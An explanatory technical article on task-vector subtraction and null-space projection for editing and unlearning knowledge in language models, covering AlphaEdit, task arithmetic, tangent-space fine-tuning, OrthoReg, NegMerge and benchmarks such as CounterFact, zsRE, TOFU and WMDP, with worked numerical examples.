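# Task-vector and null-space methods for editing and erasing knowledge in language models

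## What do these methods change inside a language model?

Task-vector and null-space methods change a trained language model by doing linear algebra on it instead of retraining it. A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its predictions depend on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Facts and habits are spread across those numbers in a form that nobody can simply look up and overwrite.

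There are practical reasons to edit or erase what a model knows. Facts go out of date, Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for the deletion of their personal data, and some of what a model has absorbed could help someone build a weapon. Retraining without the unwanted data would address these problems, but it is far too expensive to repeat for every request. A task-vector method instead takes the weight change that gave a model some behaviour and subtracts it. A null-space method makes a new weight change but confines it to directions that existing knowledge does not use. Most of the experiments use open models, whose weights anyone can download, with about 1 to 14 billion weights (also called parameters), so they provide little direct evidence about the largest commercial systems.

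### Linear layers and free directions

A model cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The vector at any stage is called the token's hidden representation. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the null-space editing method of that name, writes the representation after layer l as hˡ = hˡ⁻¹ + aˡ + mˡ. The term aˡ comes from attention, which moves information between tokens, and mˡ comes from a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately.

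Both parts consist largely of linear layers. A linear layer multiplies an input vector x by a matrix of weights W to give an output y = Wx. The output is the sum of the columns of W, each multiplied by the corresponding entry of x. For example, if x has the entries x₁, x₂ and x₃, and W has the columns w₁, w₂ and w₃, then y = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃.

Suppose the columns of W are (2, 1), (0, 3) and (1, 4). The input (1, 0, 0) gives (2, 1), and the input (0, 1, 0) gives (0, 3). Both inputs have a zero in the third position, so replacing the third column with (10, −7), or any other values, leaves their outputs unchanged. An input such as (1, 0, 1) does use the third column, and the change to (10, −7) moves its output from (3, 5) to (12, −6).

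The third direction is the null space of the inputs (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). These inputs have no component in that direction, so weight changes confined to it cannot affect their outputs. Free directions rarely line up with a single column of the weight matrix. For example, the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) leave (1, −1, 0) free, so adding a vector to the first column and subtracting the same vector from the second does not change their outputs. Three linearly independent inputs in three dimensions leave no free direction.

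A projection matrix P confines the edit so that it doesn't affect protected inputs. If those inputs are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), P has a 1 in its bottom right corner and zeros everywhere else, so for any proposed change Δ, the first two columns of ΔP are zero. In general, if the protected inputs are the columns of a matrix K₀, then (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀, which means the edited weights give the same outputs for those inputs as the original weights W. This equality is exact, but it is guaranteed only for the protected inputs and weighted sums of them.

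### The feed-forward block as a lookup

Work on facts focuses mostly on the feed-forward blocks, which hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer, the standard design for language models. Each block has two matrices with a simple non-linear function between them. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) interpret the pair as a memory in which each row of the first matrix acts as a pattern, or key. The better the incoming vector matches a key, the more the corresponding row of the second matrix, the value, contributes to the output.

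To test this, they took 160 keys from a 16-layer model, found the 25 text fragments that activated each key most, and asked graduate students to look for patterns in them. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. Fragments ending in the word "substitutes" activated one key, and descriptions of television shows activated another in a higher layer. But a typical fragment activated hundreds of the 4,096 memories in a layer at once, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual memory in it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the lookup as "one interpretation" of the block.

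Fact editing uses a coarser version of the same idea. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats the whole vector entering the second matrix, W, as the key and the whole vector leaving it as the value. The matrix then stores many pairs at once, so that WK ≈ V, where K holds the keys and V the values. For the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of", the key is the vector at the last token of "Space Needle", and the value carries what the layer contributes about the building, including its location in Seattle. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, an editor changes W so that the same key produces a different value. Because the layer is linear, the arithmetic of free directions applies to it, with K₀ now a sample of keys representing the knowledge an edit must not disturb.

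Meng, Bau and colleagues focused on the middle feed-forward layers because of an experiment called causal tracing. They gave GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, 1,000 factual statements and added noise to the vectors for the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Then they restored the original internal vectors one at a time. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the name, recovered 8.7 points. Restoring only feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs at the same token. These results are good evidence that the middle feed-forward layers take part in recalling a fact, but weaker evidence that a fact is stored in one place. Meng, Bau and colleagues themselves conjectured that any of the middle layers could store it equally well.

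### Fine-tuning, LoRA and gradient ascent

In training by gradient descent, a program measures the loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller dataset, such as legal documents or polite conversations. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights, from θ_pre to θ_ft. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) named the difference, τ = θ_ft − θ_pre, a task vector in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*.

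Training every weight takes a lot of compute and memory, so many people use LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns a correction BA, the product of a tall, thin matrix B and a short, wide matrix A. The layer then computes W₀x + BAx. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while A and B together have 65,536 if the inner dimension of their product, called the rank, is 8. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA reduced the file stored for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unchanged model. After training, a developer can add BA to W₀. If an input has no component along the rows of A, the correction doesn't change the layer's output. However, ordinary LoRA training doesn't prevent those rows from overlapping with the directions that existing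 knowledge uses.

Gradient ascent, the obvious way to make a model forget a text, reverses training by changing the weights to raise the loss on that text. The loss has no upper limit, because a probability can always fall closer to zero. When Ilharco and colleagues applied gradient ascent to GPT-2 Large with toxic comments, the share of toxic output fell from 4.8% to zero, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 16.4 to more than ten billion. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely candidates for the next token, so the model could no longer predict ordinary English.

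The usual way to limit this damage is to train on two sets of data at once. The forget set contains the material whose influence should be removed, and the retain set contains material on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In *SoK*, a survey of the field, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write the combined loss as L_f + λL_r, where L_f is the forgetting term, L_r is the retaining term, and λ is a weight the developer chooses. The two terms can still push the same model parameters in opposite directions.

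### Replacing, removing and erasing

Researchers use these tools for three purposes. One is knowledge editing, which replaces a fact. Researchers write each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Michael Jordan, plays the sport, basketball), and an edit might change the object to baseball. Whoever makes the edit knows exactly what the model should output afterwards.

Unlearning should leave the model behaving as if its training data had never included the forget set, but checking this directly would require the retraining that unlearning is meant to avoid. Ren and colleagues distinguish methods that try to remove knowledge from the weights from methods that only suppress it in the output. Suppression may be enough for filtering harmful content, but a data-protection law may require removal. They also point to growing evidence that many methods designed to remove knowledge only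 suppress it.

Concept erasure changes a model's hidden representations. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) defines it as suppressing information about a concept while preserving the rest of the representation as far as possible. For example, the concept might be gender in a system that sorts job applications. *LEACE* (2023), a widely used method, alters the representations so that no linear classifier can detect the concept.

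These methods use two operations, subtraction and projection. Subtraction changes the model's weights θ to θ_new = θ − λτ, where τ is the task vector for the unwanted behaviour and λ sets how much of it is subtracted. The formula itself does not protect the model's other abilities. Projection can be applied to a weight change Δ, giving ΔP, where P is the projection matrix, or to a hidden representation, where it removes the part that reveals a concept.

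### Benchmarks and scores

Four test sets recur throughout this literature:

- CounterFact, which Meng, Bau and colleagues built from 21,919 records, tests whether an edit can install a false statement, such as that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, without spilling over onto similar subjects.
- zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, tests whether an edit can add a correct answer to a factual question.
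- TOFU, from Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, tests whether a model can forget some of 200 invented authors after fine-tuning on 20 questions and answers about each.
- WMDP, from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, uses multiple-choice questions to test for knowledge close to what a person would need for biological, chemical or cyber attacks.

Editing papers report three main scores, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) explain in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* with the Michael Jordan edit. Efficacy measures whether the model now prefers "baseball" on the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation measures the same for rewordings, such as "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Specificity measures whether the model still says that Kobe Bryant plays basketball. All three are necessary. Meng, Bau and colleagues used plain fine-tuning on single CounterFact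 facts to edit GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. Efficacy was 100% and generalisation 96.6%, but specificity fell from 83.0% to 10.3% because the model was giving the new answer for almost everyone.

Scores with the same name can measure different things. On CounterFact, an edit counts as effective if the model gives the new object a higher probability than the old one, and unedited GPT-2 XL already passed that test 22.2% of the time. On zsRE, the new answer must be the model's top prediction. Tests of specificity vary most. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) measures whether predictions for neighbouring subjects stay unchanged, whereas *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) tests an edit about Superman with a question about baseball's home-run record. Edits are most likely to spill over to closely related subjects, so the baseball question is an easy test.

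zsRE has the same weakness. Its specificity items are unrelated facts, and in the GPT-2 XL experiments of Meng, Bau and colleagues every editing method scored between 23.2% and 24.9% on them, against 24.2% for the unedited model. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) found a further problem: only about 33% of those items matched what Llama 3 answered before any edit. A model cannot show damage to a fact it never had, so a steady zsRE specificity score is weak evidence that an edit was clean.

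Unlearning needs different scores. On TOFU, Maini and colleagues measure forget quality by statistically comparing the unlearned model with one never trained on the authors to be forgotten. This comparison is possible because GPT-4 invented the authors, so a model can learn about them only through fine-tuning. They measure model utility on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts. None of the four standard methods they tried produced effective forgetting. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) describes TOFU as the field's "de facto testbed".

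A method succeeds on WMDP if the model scores close to 25%, the rate expected from guessing on four-choice questions, and loses little on a general exam such as MMLU. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows the common set-up, with papers on hazardous topics as the forget set and Wikipedia text as the retain set. According to Li and colleagues, a low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but a high score does not prove that it could plan an attack.

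### Damage and survival

The usual scores capture only part of the unintended damage such a change does to a model. *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad* (2026) applied a thousand edits to a model, one after another. With a cautiously tuned LoRA editor, the model answered multiple-choice questions exactly as well as before but became substantially worse at judging which of several retrieved documents to believe. Efficacy, generalisation and specificity scores would all miss this because they measure the model's answers, not how it weighs evidence.

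The other test is whether the change survives later training. Developers routinely fine-tune a model after editing it, and anyone who downloads an open model can do the same. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) used AlphaEdit to put 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama 2, then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on unrelated data. The success rate of the edits fell from 93.23% to 50.45%, the largest drop in the study. Facts from the original training seem to hold up better. In *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025), about 80% of them survived each fine-tuning task, whichever editing method came first. With unlearning, the worry is that further training will bring back the removed knowledge.

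## How does subtracting a task vector remove a behaviour?

To make a model less toxic, a developer first makes a copy of it more toxic by fine-tuning the copy on toxic comments. The developer then subtracts the resulting task vector τ, scaled by a coefficient λ, from the original weights θ₀. This operation, called negation, gives the edited weights θ₀ − λτ.

Suppose a model had only two weights, θ₀ = (3, 5), and fine-tuning moved them to (4, 3). The task vector is the difference, (1, −2). Subtracting all of it from the original weights (λ = 1) gives (2, 7), and subtracting half of it (λ = 0.5) gives (2.5, 6). The edited weights lie on the straight line from the fine-tuned weights through the original ones, beyond the original. Once the vector exists, the subtraction needs no further training, and the edited model takes no more compute to run than the original. However, the vector only fits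 models with the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues, who introduced the method, only combined models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

The researchers chose λ by trying values from 0 to 1 and testing each edited model on data not used in fine-tuning. They kept the largest λ that met a limit on side effects. For language models, perplexity on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, had to stay within 0.5 of its original value. For image classifiers, the edited model had to keep at least 95% of its accuracy on a control task. This procedure removes as much of the behaviour as the limit allows. The small side effects in these experiments are therefore partly a result of how the researchers chose λ, and the amount of behaviour removed is more informative.

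### The original experiments

Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, a 2019 language model with fewer than a billion weights, on online comments with high toxicity scores. They sampled 1,000 texts from each version of the model, using the opening "I don't care if this is controversial" to provoke toxic output, and counted the toxic texts with an automatic classifier. Fine-tuning raised the toxic share from 4.8% to 57%. Subtracting the task vector from the original model instead lowered the share to 0.8%, while perplexity rose from 16.4 to 16.9.

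They ran the same kind of test on CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. They made task vectors for eight tasks, including recognising handwritten digits, car models and satellite photographs, and subtracted one vector at a time. The control task was ImageNet, a standard test of recognising everyday objects. In the largest CLIP model, subtraction lowered average accuracy on the target tasks from 64.8% to 19.0% and ImageNet accuracy from 75.5% to 72.9%.

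| Version of the model | Toxic outputs, GPT-2 Large | WikiText perplexity | Target accuracy, CLIP | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.8% | 16.4 | 64.8% | 75.5% |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 57% | 16.6 | 94.0% | 72.6% |
| Task vector subtracted | 0.8% | 16.9 | 19.0% | 72.9% |
| Random vector added | 4.8% | 16.4 | 60.9% | 72.9% |
| Gradient ascent on the target | 0.0% | over 10 billion | 3.9% | 16.3% |
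| Fine-tuned on non-toxic comments | 1.8% | 17.2 | – | – |

The random vector had the same length as the task vector in every layer, so its failure shows that direction matters, not just size. Training on non-toxic comments removed less toxicity than subtraction and raised perplexity more. Gradient ascent ruined both CLIP and GPT-2 Large.

The toxicity result is still modest evidence, because it rests on a fall from about 48 toxic texts to 8, with one opening phrase and one classifier. The effect was weaker in smaller models, with toxic output falling from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small. Ilharco and colleagues saw the same trend on RealToxicityPrompts, a larger set of prompts taken from natural text, but considerable toxicity remained on the hardest prompts. They measured these models straight after the edit, so their results don't show whether the behaviour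 would return after further fine-tuning.

The average for CLIP combines very different results on individual tasks. Accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from 76.4% to 2.7%, while accuracy on SUN397, a set of scenes such as churches and towers, only fell from 68.3% to 50.8%. Guessing among ten digits would give about 10%, so to score 2.7% on MNIST, the edited model must still respond to which digit is in the picture and then avoid the right answer. Negation seems to have pushed the model away from correct answers without removing its ability to tell the digits apart. That may be acceptable for suppressing toxic language, but it is poorly suited to unlearning, which aims for a model that behaves as if it had never seen the data.

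Negation also works less well when the model already shows the behaviour strongly. Across image tasks, subtraction reduced accuracy less where fine-tuning had improved it less. On celebrity recognition, for example, fine-tuning brought only small gains and subtraction caused relatively little forgetting. This limits negation's use for removing knowledge, because people will often want to remove what a model knows well. For such cases, Ilharco and colleagues suggested a gentler use of gradient ascent. They fine-tuned CLIP with it, then moved the original weights only part of the way towards those of the badly degraded model it produced. On their image tasks, this gave a better balance between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than negation did.

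*Task Vector Bases* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) lists later work that used negation to reduce untruthful answers, social biases and hallucinations. Others have adapted negation to unlearn specific data or, in contrastive weight steering, to weaken a trait. All these uses require that subtracting the vector has little effect on everything else the model does.

### Why subtraction can harm a second task

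A first-order expansion shows when this condition fails. It treats the loss as a straight line close to θ₀, which is reasonable for small changes. Let A be the behaviour to remove, B an ability to keep, and L_B(θ) the loss on B when the weights are θ. Subtracting A's task vector then gives

L_B(θ₀ − λτ_A) ≈ L_B(θ₀) − λ τ_A · ∇L_B(θ₀).

The gradient ∇L_B(θ₀) points in the direction in which the loss on B rises fastest, and the dot stands for multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Fine-tuning on B moves the weights against this gradient, so a short training run gives τ_B ≈ −η∇L_B(θ₀), where η is a positive number that reflects how far the run moved. Substituting this into the first formula gives

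L_B(θ₀ − λτ_A) ≈ L_B(θ₀) + (λ/η) τ_A · τ_B.

If the two updates overlap, τ_A · τ_B is positive, and removing A raises the loss on B. If they are orthogonal, the product is zero and the loss on B doesn't change to first order. If they point in opposing directions, the product is negative and removing A lowers the loss on B.

In the two-weight example, τ_A is (1, −2). Subtracting it leaves the loss on a second task with the vector (2, 1) roughly unchanged, because the dot product of the two vectors is 1 × 2 + (−2) × 1 = 0. A task with the vector (1, −1) overlaps with A, because its dot product with τ_A is 1 × 1 + (−2) × (−1) = 3. With λ = 0.5 and η = 1, subtracting τ_A raises that task's loss by about 1.5.

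The formula also helps explain why negation is weaker against well-established behaviour. If B is A itself, the loss rises by (λ/η) times the squared length of τ_A. Fine-tuning changes a model little if it already has the behaviour, so the task vector tends to be short and subtracting it has little effect. Ilharco and colleagues gave a similar explanation: when fine-tuning barely helps, the vector points less clearly towards improvement, so its opposite points less clearly towards harm.

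They also found that most pairs of their CLIP task vectors were close to perpendicular, which fits the small losses on ImageNet. The largest overlaps were between related tasks, such as reading handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, or classifying two sets of satellite images. The expansion predicts that removing one of these skills would damage the others, but the main negation tests used ImageNet as the control, so they provide little evidence about closely related tasks.

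Subtracting τ_A can still damage task B even when the two task vectors are perpendicular. If the original model is already very good at B, the gradient of the loss L_B is close to zero, so the first-order term almost vanishes however much the vectors overlap. Any damage then comes mainly from the curvature of the loss, through the term ½λ² τ_A · Hτ_A, where H is the matrix of second derivatives of L_B. Because this term depends on λ², doubling λ can quadruple the damage.

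Overlap also matters when a developer wants to store many vectors. A full task vector is as large as the model, and a developer who may later need to remove any of many skills has to keep a vector for each. Zeng and colleagues compress a collection of vectors into a smaller number of mixtures and reconstruct each vector as needed. The reconstruction error is a mixture of the tasks' vectors, so subtracting an imperfect copy can also subtract or add a little of other skills. Their bounds on unlearning error therefore depend on the accuracy of the reconstruction.

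### Weight disentanglement

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, gave a name to the property that makes clean subtraction possible: weight disentanglement. Suppose each task has its own set of inputs, such as pictures of cars or pictures of digits, and the sets do not overlap. In a weight-disentangled model, each task vector changes the outputs only for its own inputs. If f(x; θ) is the model's output for input x, and D is the set of inputs for the task to be removed, this means that

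f(x; θ₀ − λτ) = f(x; θ₀) for every x outside D.

A null-space constraint enforces a similar equality for a chosen set of protected inputs. Ordinary fine-tuning does not, so if the equality holds under plain negation, it holds by chance or because of some property of the model.

Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested how much task vectors interfere with each other. For pairs of tasks, they measured how often the model's predictions on one task changed when they also applied the other task's vector. In CLIP, few predictions changed close to the original weights, but more changed once the scaling factors went above 1. This helps explain why the best scaling factor λ is usually below 1.

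The property appears to come from pre-training, the long first stage of training on general data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues repeated the experiment with image models of the same design that started from random weights. After fine-tuning on single tasks, the smallest model averaged 48.5% accuracy. When they added the eight task vectors together, accuracy was 5.5%, about the same as for the untrained model. Nobody has fully explained how pre-training separates tasks in this way, and the thesis *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) calls it an open question.

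Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* that weight disentanglement also describes success more than it explains it. A model has the property exactly when task vectors do not interfere, so a developer cannot use the definition alone to predict whether a subtraction will leave other behaviours intact. The property also fits language less easily than images. Photographs of cars and digits form separate sets, but toxic comments share most of their vocabulary and grammar with ordinary ones, and a question about a fact to be forgotten may look almost the same as a question about a fact to be kept.

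### Fine-tuning in the tangent space

One possible explanation for task arithmetic is that fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the model's output is almost a linear function of the change:

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ · ∇f(x; θ₀).

If this approximation were accurate, adding or subtracting task vectors would add or subtract their effects on the output. The right-hand side is called the linearised model, and the functions it can represent form the tangent space of the original model.

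Sun and Raskutti (2026) give some theoretical support for this view in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*. They prove that a transformer fine-tuned from pre-trained weights approaches its linearised version as its layers become wider, with an error roughly proportional to one over the square root of the width. From this they derive an account of negation and recover the weight disentanglement condition. Their proof assumes very wide layers and a learning rate that shrinks as the width grows, and it covers predicting a number, whereas a language model predicts tokens.

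Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues tested the explanation on CLIP models and found that it doesn't hold. They took task vectors from ordinary fine-tuning and applied them to the linearised model, which would have made little difference if fine-tuning had stayed in the linear range. Instead, accuracy on single tasks dropped clearly. In the largest model, the sum of eight task vectors gave an average accuracy of 75.2% when linearised, compared with 85.1% for the actual model, so the non-linear part of the network contributed to accuracy.

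For removing skills, however, the linearised model was better. With the same vectors, average target accuracy fell to 12.1% in the largest linearised model, compared with 18.0% in the ordinary one, though ImageNet accuracy was 0.7 points lower. This suggested training the linearised model directly, so that the task vectors suit the model they are subtracted from. With this method, called tangent-space fine-tuning, target accuracy in the largest model fell to 7.9%, and ImageNet accuracy was 72.5%, the same as for ordinary negation. In the smallest model, target accuracy fell to 10.9%, compared with 24.0% for ordinary negation.

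Linearising a model does not remove overlap, because subtracting τ still changes the output for an input x whenever τ · ∇f(x; θ₀) is not zero. It seems to help that the gradients in CLIP are already fairly specific to each kind of image. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues examined a linearised model trained on satellite photographs, the components it used were much more active on those photographs than on pictures of cars.

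Tangent-space fine-tuning takes more computation than ordinary fine-tuning, because the developer has to compute the gradient term as well as the ordinary output, both during training and when running the edited model. Liu and colleagues compared training time and peak memory for the largest CLIP model on the car task. Ordinary fine-tuning took 158 minutes and 42.6 gigabytes, while tangent-space fine-tuning took 281 minutes and 68.0 gigabytes.

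### OrthoReg

Liu and colleagues looked for a more efficient way to produce vectors that can be subtracted without affecting other tasks. They begin with an ideal case called task-feature specialisation, in which each task relies on its own columns of the weight matrices. If recognising cars and recognising digits used separate columns, fine-tuning on digits would leave the car columns almost unchanged, and subtracting the digit vector would not affect car recognition. They prove that, under the linear approximation, specialisation leads to weight disentanglement. With some further assumptions about the layer's inputs, it also makes different tasks' columns perpendicular.

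Liu and colleagues found that the columns in a CLIP model are close to perpendicular, and they treat this as a sign that the model has specialised. This is weak evidence, because columns of random numbers are also nearly perpendicular when they have hundreds of entries, and Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that task arithmetic fails in models that start from random weights. Liu and colleagues also say that full specialisation rarely holds in practice, since different tasks often share features.

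Their method, OrthoReg, therefore acts on the task vector instead of the original model. During fine-tuning it adds a penalty to the usual loss:

L = L_task + γ Σ ‖ΔWᵀΔW − I‖².

Here ΔW is the change to one layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, the squared double bars mean the sum of the squared entries, and the sum runs over all the linear layers that fine-tuning changes. γ sets the strength of the penalty, which is zero when the columns of each ΔW have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The task vector is then subtracted as before.

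It is not obvious why perpendicular columns within one task's update should keep that update away from another task. The proof relies on three assumptions:

- The linear approximation is accurate.
- The gradients for different inputs of the same task point in roughly the same direction, so that the task's vector can stand in for them.
- The updates for different tasks behave like independent random draws from the matrices with perpendicular columns. Two such draws are very likely to be almost perpendicular to each other.

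The measurements on CLIP cast doubt on the first assumption. The third is least plausible for fine-tuning runs that start from the same weights and use similar data, because those runs are not independent, and this is also where the assumption matters most. The penalty is computed for each task separately, so if two runs produced the same matrix with perpendicular columns, both penalties would be zero even though the overlap was complete.

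The experiments are more encouraging than the proof. With OrthoReg, the vectors for different image tasks were visibly closer to perpendicular, and negation removed more of the target skill in most settings. These are the results for the largest CLIP model:

| Fine-tuning method | Target accuracy without OrthoReg | Target accuracy with OrthoReg | ImageNet accuracy, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
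| All weights | 18.1% | 16.3% | 74.4% → 75.4% |
| Tangent space | 8.4% | 8.4% | 74.4% → 74.9% |
| Attention layers only | 24.9% | 14.7% | 76.4% → 75.4% |
| LoRA on attention layers | 22.2% | 13.9% | 75.8% → 74.5% |

The two largest improvements came with a loss of about one point on ImageNet. The test allowed ImageNet accuracy to fall to 95% of the original 77.4%, or about 73.6%, and both of those baselines were well above that limit. The search for the scaling factor stopped at 1, so subtracting more of the ordinary vectors might have narrowed the gap. The result for full fine-tuning is clearer because both numbers improved, although the gain in forgetting was only 1.8 points. That gain was larger in the smallest model, where target accuracy fell from 25.1% to 18.6%.

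Tangent-space fine-tuning still removed the most from the largest model, but OrthoReg takes less time and memory. On the car task, full fine-tuning with the OrthoReg penalty took 177 minutes and used 44.5 gigabytes. These comparisons all use image classifiers, so they do not show whether OrthoReg would help with forgetting in language models.

### When the tasks are related

*When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids the linear approximation. It studies a non-linear transformer with one layer and one attention head on yes-or-no tasks. Each task has a pattern μ, and the right answer depends on whether μ or −μ appears more often in the input. The value α = μ₁ · μ₂ measures how similar two tasks are, from −1 for opposite tasks to 1 for identical ones.

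Li and colleagues consider a model with the weights θ₀ + τ₁ + kτ₂, where the aim is to keep task 1 and lose task 2. A negative k subtracts the second vector. They prove the following for three cases:

- **Unrelated tasks (α = 0):** any k of zero or below works, although the possible error on task 1 grows in proportion to the size of k.
- **Opposed tasks (α < 0):** subtraction works for a range of negative values of k.
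- **Aligned tasks (α > 0):** the theorem gives no guarantee for subtraction. It covers only tasks that are not too closely aligned, and only small values of k that are zero or positive.

The guarantee for unrelated tasks holds even at k = 0, where nothing is subtracted, because the starting model has not learned task 2. The theorem therefore covers only leaving a skill out of a model, which is easier than removing one that the model learned during pre-training.

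An experiment with coloured digits followed the same pattern. An image model had to decide whether digits were odd or even, and Li and colleagues made two tasks unrelated, aligned or opposed by changing how red and green matched the answers. For unrelated tasks, the best subtraction reduced accuracy on task 2 to 50.3%, the level of guessing, and left task 1 at 95.0%. For aligned tasks, no amount of subtraction worked better than leaving the second vector out, and accuracy on task 2 stayed at 90.5%. For opposed tasks, accuracy on task 2 fell to 5.0%, far below guessing, as with CLIP on handwritten digits.

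Li and colleagues also tested Phi-1.5, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on the first two Harry Potter books and *Pride and Prejudice*, then subtracted a task vector for the first Harry Potter book. They measured what remained with Rouge-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that the model's output shares with the original text. The score fell by 37.2% for the first Harry Potter book, 34.7% for the second and 15.1% for *Pride and Prejudice*. They estimated alignment with the first book at 0.50 for the second Harry Potter book and 0.24 for *Pride and Prejudice*, so the score fell further for the more closely aligned book, as the theory predicts.

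Making the task vector with LoRA narrowed the damage somewhat, with scores falling by 35.5%, 24.1% and 13.8%. A publisher who wanted the whole series removed might welcome the effect on the second book, but neither vector would have met a request to forget one book and keep its sequel.

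## How is subtraction used to make language models forget data or lose a trait?

To make a language model forget a set of documents, a developer can train a copy of the model on them until it overfits and has largely memorised them, then subtract the resulting task vector from the original model. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) describes this method with the whole vector subtracted (λ = 1). With LoRA, the developer can do the subtraction simply by flipping the sign of only one of the two small matrices, as *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (2024) notes. Flipping both would leave the original change intact, because (−B)(−A) = BA.

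The developer also has to choose where the copy starts. On TOFU, a pre-trained model θ₀ first learns about all 200 invented authors and becomes θ_full, and some of the authors then have to go. The plain recipe trains θ_full further on those authors. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, return to θ₀ instead and train it on the forget set alone to get θ_fgt. The edited model is then

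θ_new = θ_full − (θ_fgt − θ₀).

This vector contains only what the model learns from the forget set, but to compute it, a developer needs a copy of the model from before it was trained on that data. No useful earlier copy exists for knowledge the model learned in pre-training.

### Damage and instability

Plain subtraction often damages knowledge that the developer wants to keep. Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 weights that moved most when they subtracted the vector for 1% of TOFU, and most of them moved in a direction that raises the loss on the retain set. Subtraction also reduced extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short opening to reproduce the rest of an answer. In Llama-3.2 1B, extraction strength for the retained authors fell from 0.737 to 0.207, averaged over removing 1%, 5% and 10% of the data, so the model lost most of what it had memorised about those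 authors.

A theorem from Zeng and colleagues helps explain this. If the cosine of the angle between any two task vectors is at most ε in absolute value, subtracting one of them raises the loss on another task by at most LC(3/2 + ε), where L is a constant for the other task and C is a constant that is small when fine-tuning changes the weights little. Going from complete overlap (ε = 1) to almost perpendicular vectors only lowers this limit from 2.5LC to about 1.5LC. Keeping the limit low therefore depends mostly on keeping C small, so the guarantee is weakest for a recipe that deliberately overfits.

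The other weakness is that results depend heavily on how the developer fine-tunes the copy. Kim, Han and Choe (2024) tested this in *NegMerge* on the smallest of three CLIP image classifiers. Depending on the fine-tuning settings, the accuracy left on the target task varied by up to 15 percentage points, and the settings that forgot most tended to reduce ImageNet accuracy most. Developers usually respond by fine-tuning many copies and trying about 20 values of λ on each, which means 600 rounds of testing for 30 copies. Subtracting one vector after another to meet repeated deletion requests can also make a model unstable, according to work reviewed in *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI*.

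### Keeping the entries that agree

NegMerge uses all the fine-tuned copies instead of discarding all but the best. Kim and colleagues reasoned that if an entry of the task vector has the same sign in every copy, the forget set probably caused it, whereas an entry that flips between copies reflects the training settings. The method averages the vectors and sets every entry with a disagreement to zero:

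τ_merged = (1/n) Σ τₖ ⊙ m,

where n is the number of copies, m has a 1 for each entry whose sign agrees in all of them and a 0 elsewhere, and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. For example, the vectors (0.2, 0.1, −0.3), (0.4, −0.1, −0.1) and (0.3, 0.2, −0.2) merge into (0.3, 0, −0.2). The developer then needs to search for λ only once.

With 30 copies of the smallest CLIP model, NegMerge lowered average accuracy on eight target tasks to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector. ImageNet accuracy was almost the same, at 60.4% and 60.6%. Averaging the vectors without the sign rule gave 22.5%, so the rule accounts for more than half of the gain. A reversed test on pictures of cars supports the reasoning behind the rule. Subtracting only the entries whose signs agreed left 27.4% accuracy, compared with 40.2% for those whose signs disagreed.

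The merged vector changes 5–10% of the model's weights. The sign rule accounts for only part of this sparsity, because nearly half the entries in each single vector were already zero. Of the entries that fine-tuning did change, the sign rule kept roughly 10–18%.

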